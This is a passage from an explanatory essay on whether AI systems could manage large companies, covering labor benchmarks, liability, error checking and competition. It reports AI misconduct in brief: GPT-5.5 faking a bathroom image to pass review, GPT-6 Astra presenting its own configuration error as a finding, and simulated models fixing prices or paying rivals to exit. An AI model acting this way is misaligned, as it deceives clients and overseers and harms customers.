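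A reader of Dwarkesh Podcast also objected that two agents sharing a project's fixed computing budget each get half and spend some of it communicating, so one agent is often the better choice unless the work is urgent. If so, companies might use far fewer copies than Patel expects, at least while computing is scarce.

Patel expects AI-run companies to grow much larger than today's. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because organizing work internally can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If coordinating copies of an AI costs almost nothing, companies should do more of their work internally. But Patel doesn't think a single company would necessarily take over the economy, because even a very large company needs profits and losses to show whether its plans are working. He also accepts that outside shareholders would know almost nothing compared with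 the AI in charge, which would make human oversight harder than it is now.

### Progress on long projects

Recent progress is probably the best reason to take Patel's scenario seriously. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. The projects took the original freelancers 29 hours on average. Human experts decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

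When the test came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, roughly twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled about every three months, but that pace can't continue, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

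Agents can also keep working for much longer than they could in the early vending trials. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the model took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that one engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a new operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 helper agents for eight days to produce one that runs on a laptop. Coordinating that many agents is already something like managing a large department.

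However, both projects gave the agents quick and reliable feedback. A proof checker rejects a faulty step at once, and it's quickly clear whether an operating system starts. A company that opens 50 stores in a new country may wait years to learn whether that was a good idea, and even then it won't know what would have happened if it hadn't opened them.

Project length may be the wrong thing to measure. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some jobs in minutes that take a person hours. An AI that can complete a six-month project might therefore be unable to run a company for a week.

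### What tests of office work leave out

TheAgentCompany, published in December 2024 by researchers led by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early attempt to test AI across a whole office. It simulated a small software company and gave agents 175 tasks, with AI playing their colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the right person on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

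Newer tests rely more on professionals' work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take about a day. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares it with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, which has two-hour tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. OpenAI now uses a successor, GDPval v2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

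Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for changes. Epoch has handed over one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. In a later round of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

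| Test | Best reported result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 24% of tasks (December 2024) | Real colleagues and customers |
| GDPval | As good as a professional on 74% of tasks (February 2026) | Finding out what the client wants |
| APEX-Agents | 30% of tasks (February 2026) | Follow-up questions, use of the web |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) | Client contact, physical work, long-term results |
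| Epoch AI's own work | 65% of requirements (October 2026) | Running the organization as a whole |

The exclusions listed in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* cover a large part of what managers do. In all of these tests, somebody has already decided that the task is worth doing. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly, people would still have to plan, delegate and check the results. Those are roughly a manager's duties, so the tests mostly measure the work a manager hands to someone else.

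One informal trial, described in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, came closer to testing management. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and estimated that it had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

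Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped before any customers paid, partly because he worried the business would charge them for something poor. He thinks AI probably can't yet run a business consistently on its own, though he suspects this one could work with a few hours of human help a week.

If AI does learn to manage, the change may be gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on written tasks. The study found steady improvement across many kinds of work and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Owners may therefore get some warning, although the study covered only tasks a language model could attempt in text.

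### Who takes responsibility

OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued both sides of the question. In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler), he said he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive, and "shame on me" if it wasn't. He also predicted that AI would run 85% of a significant OpenAI division within a few years. He imagined keeping the public part of his job while the AI made the decisions.

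By July 2026 Altman was saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO", because they want to know which person is responsible. This was only partly the reversal that The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* describes. He had already told Cowen that people trust other people more than AI, even when they shouldn't, and that society could take much longer to get comfortable with AI leaders than to build them. His view of AI's abilities changed more. In 2025 he expected AI to be good at most decisions fairly soon, but in 2026 he said it seems to "really deeply struggle" with a kind of judgment that people are very good at.

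The law gives people a reason to want a human in charge, since an AI can't be sent to prison. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

A company could answer this by paying a human to sign while the AI decides. Nobody can personally check the accounts of a company with $7.5 billion in revenue, and human chief executives already rely on auditors and internal controls. Liability therefore seems to require a responsible person and good records more than it requires a human to make the business decisions. (Company law may separately require human directors.)

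Trust is a broader problem. Matt Heimer, an editor at Fortune, says that a company can't succeed at the very top of the list without "persuading millions of people to trust you". But customers mostly judge a company by its products and how it treats them. Few people who pick up a prescription could name the head of McKesson, the drug distributor that ranks eighth. Banks, regulators and large business customers do care who is in charge, and they may demand years of good results before they accept an AI.

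### Unwritten knowledge and physical work

Managers know many things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier exaggerates and which rule everyone ignores. Cowen asked Altman how OpenAI learns about countries like Saudi Arabia before making deals there. Altman said it brings in experts, and that he would be surprised if GPT-6 made them unnecessary. Epoch AI's tests also suggest that AI lacks some of what experts know. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's graphics, it still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

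Patel replies that copying solves most of this problem. When a human manager retires, the company loses decades of knowledge, but whatever one AI learns can be shared with every copy. The first AI still has to learn it, though. An AI that takes over an existing company could ask the staff, but employees who expect it to replace them have a good reason not to share what they know.

Physical operations are a weaker objection, at least to AI management. An AI can hire people to drive trucks and stock shelves, as Luna did in San Francisco. Only Patel's fully automated company needs robots, which are still limited in what they can do. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Working in a real warehouse is much harder.

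### Whether small errors add up

People sometimes argue that AI can't run anything large because small errors compound. If an AI gets each decision right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 1,000 decisions in a row right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 decisions, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts any single error as total failure. No company run by people could meet that standard. Companies survive because they find and undo most of their mistakes. For example, an accountant notices that the company has paid an invoice twice, or a customer sends back an item the company shipped by mistake.

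The next table shows how checking changes the result for 1,000 decisions at 99.9% reliability.

| Errors caught and reversed | Chance that no error remains |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Catching 90% of errors helps as much as making the AI itself ten times more reliable, and it may be much easier.

The damage from a mistake also depends on how quickly someone notices it. If an AI prices an item $1 too low in 1,000 stores that each sell 20 a day, the company loses $20,000 if someone notices after a day and $600,000 if it takes a month. Some actions, such as buying a competitor or leaking customers' data, are hard to reverse even if someone notices the mistake immediately. A sensible scaffold would let the AI make reversible decisions quickly and require several checks before actions that are hard to reverse.

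For a large company, the main concern is the number of errors that are both ruinous and irreversible. If an AI makes a million decisions a year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the company, the company has a 37% chance of surviving the year. A supervisor who caught 19 of every 20 ruinous decisions, like the one in the earlier shop example, would raise that to 95%.

A lot depends on whether AI can catch its own mistakes, and the evidence is mixed. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrate their own work, and that adding a second "critic" agent, which inspects the work and sends it back, improves the results. But when it used an AI to judge whether projects were good enough for a client, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts accepted only 6.25%. At least 65% of the work the AI judge accepted was therefore below standard. In one case, GPT-5.5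 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which a judge could have noticed only by opening the 3D model. Current agents aren't very good at using that kind of software.

An AI can also mistake the effects of its own error for a discovery. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI running a company could similarly conclude that nobody wanted a product and drop it, when customers couldn't buy it because the website wouldn't accept payments for it.

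More checking isn't always better. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for an academic paper and had other agents criticize the draft, the model added a new analysis for every criticism and cut nothing, so the paper grew to 182 pages. Somebody has to judge which criticisms to ignore.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The table's figures hold only if the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the worker's. In Patel's company, the checker may be a copy of the worker, with the same blind spots. Suppose the model can't recognize half of all errors, and each copy catches 90% of the rest. One checker would then raise the chance that 1,000 decisions will leave no uncaught error from 37% to only 58%. A second would raise it to 60%, and even a hundred couldn't raise it above 61%.

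Shared errors also make disasters larger. Suppose copies of an AI manage 1,000 stores, and each day every store faces the same decision, with a 0.1% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, about one store gets it wrong each day, which the company can easily absorb. If all the copies make the same errors, the average is still one error a day, but most days have none, and over a year there is a 31% chance that all 1,000 stores get it wrong on at least one day.

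The obvious remedy is to add variety, for example by having a model from one developer check another's work, or by trying a new policy in ten stores before using it everywhere. Patel suggests giving more money and computing to the departments that do best, which only works if the departments differ. Human companies have a similar problem when everyone defers to the boss, but their managers at least have different experience.

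### Rivals with the same models

Even a very capable AI might not earn a company much if competitors can buy it too. Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $90 to make and deliver, and AI management cuts the cost to $60. The profit on each sale rises from $10 to $40. Then the company's rivals adopt the same model and cut prices. If competition brings the profit margin back to 10%, the price falls to about $67 and the profit to about $7, which is less than before anyone used AI.

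Revenue falls as well. A company with $10 billion in sales that sold the same number of products at the new price would take in $6.7 billion, which is below the current Fortune 500 threshold. It would need to sell 50% more products to get back to $10 billion. Altman told Cowen that he expects margins to fall dramatically on most goods and services, but that most companies like OpenAI will make more money because they will sell so much more.

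Patel answers that companies will compete on what their rivals can't copy. General Motors could run the same AI engineers as Tesla, but it wouldn't have the driving data that Tesla used to train its self-driving software. This helps established companies most. An AI that founded a company would have the same model as everyone else and no data of its own, which is another reason to expect takeovers of established companies before new giants.

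AI-run companies might also avoid competing. In Andon Labs' simulations, several models fixed prices. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 paid competitors to leave a market and raised its prices once it was alone. Some models cooperated in possibly harmless ways, such as buying together for bulk discounts. A real company that behaved like Sonnet 4.6 could face large fines, so collusion isn't a dependable source of profit.

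Even if competition erased the advantage of using AI managers, that wouldn't show that an AI can't run a leading company. The Fortune 500 always has 500 companies, so if every company used AI managers, every company on the list would be AI-run, however thin its margins.

### Large companies with few employees

If AI were already replacing managers at large companies, we might expect some of those companies to have very few employees. About 30 of the Fortune 500 have fewer than 5,000, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *How many Fortune 500 companies will have fewer than 5000 employees*, though this figure comes from the page's list of relevant factors and isn't an official count. A company with fewer than 5,000 employees needs revenue of more than $1.5 million per employee to make the list, over twice the average.

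The forecasting page lists reasons the number could rise, including layoffs at existing companies and the arrival of new AI companies that already have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. It also lists mergers of small companies into larger ones as a reason the number could fall.

A small workforce is weak evidence of AI management, though. A fuel trading company can take in billions with a few hundred people and no AI, because its revenue includes the price of the fuel. Contractors also distort the figures because they aren't counted as employees, as the supposed one-person companies show. Even a company that replaced 9,000 of its 10,000 employees with AI could still have humans choose every product, price and acquisition. And if an AI managed all 10,000 employees, the company's revenue per employee might not change.
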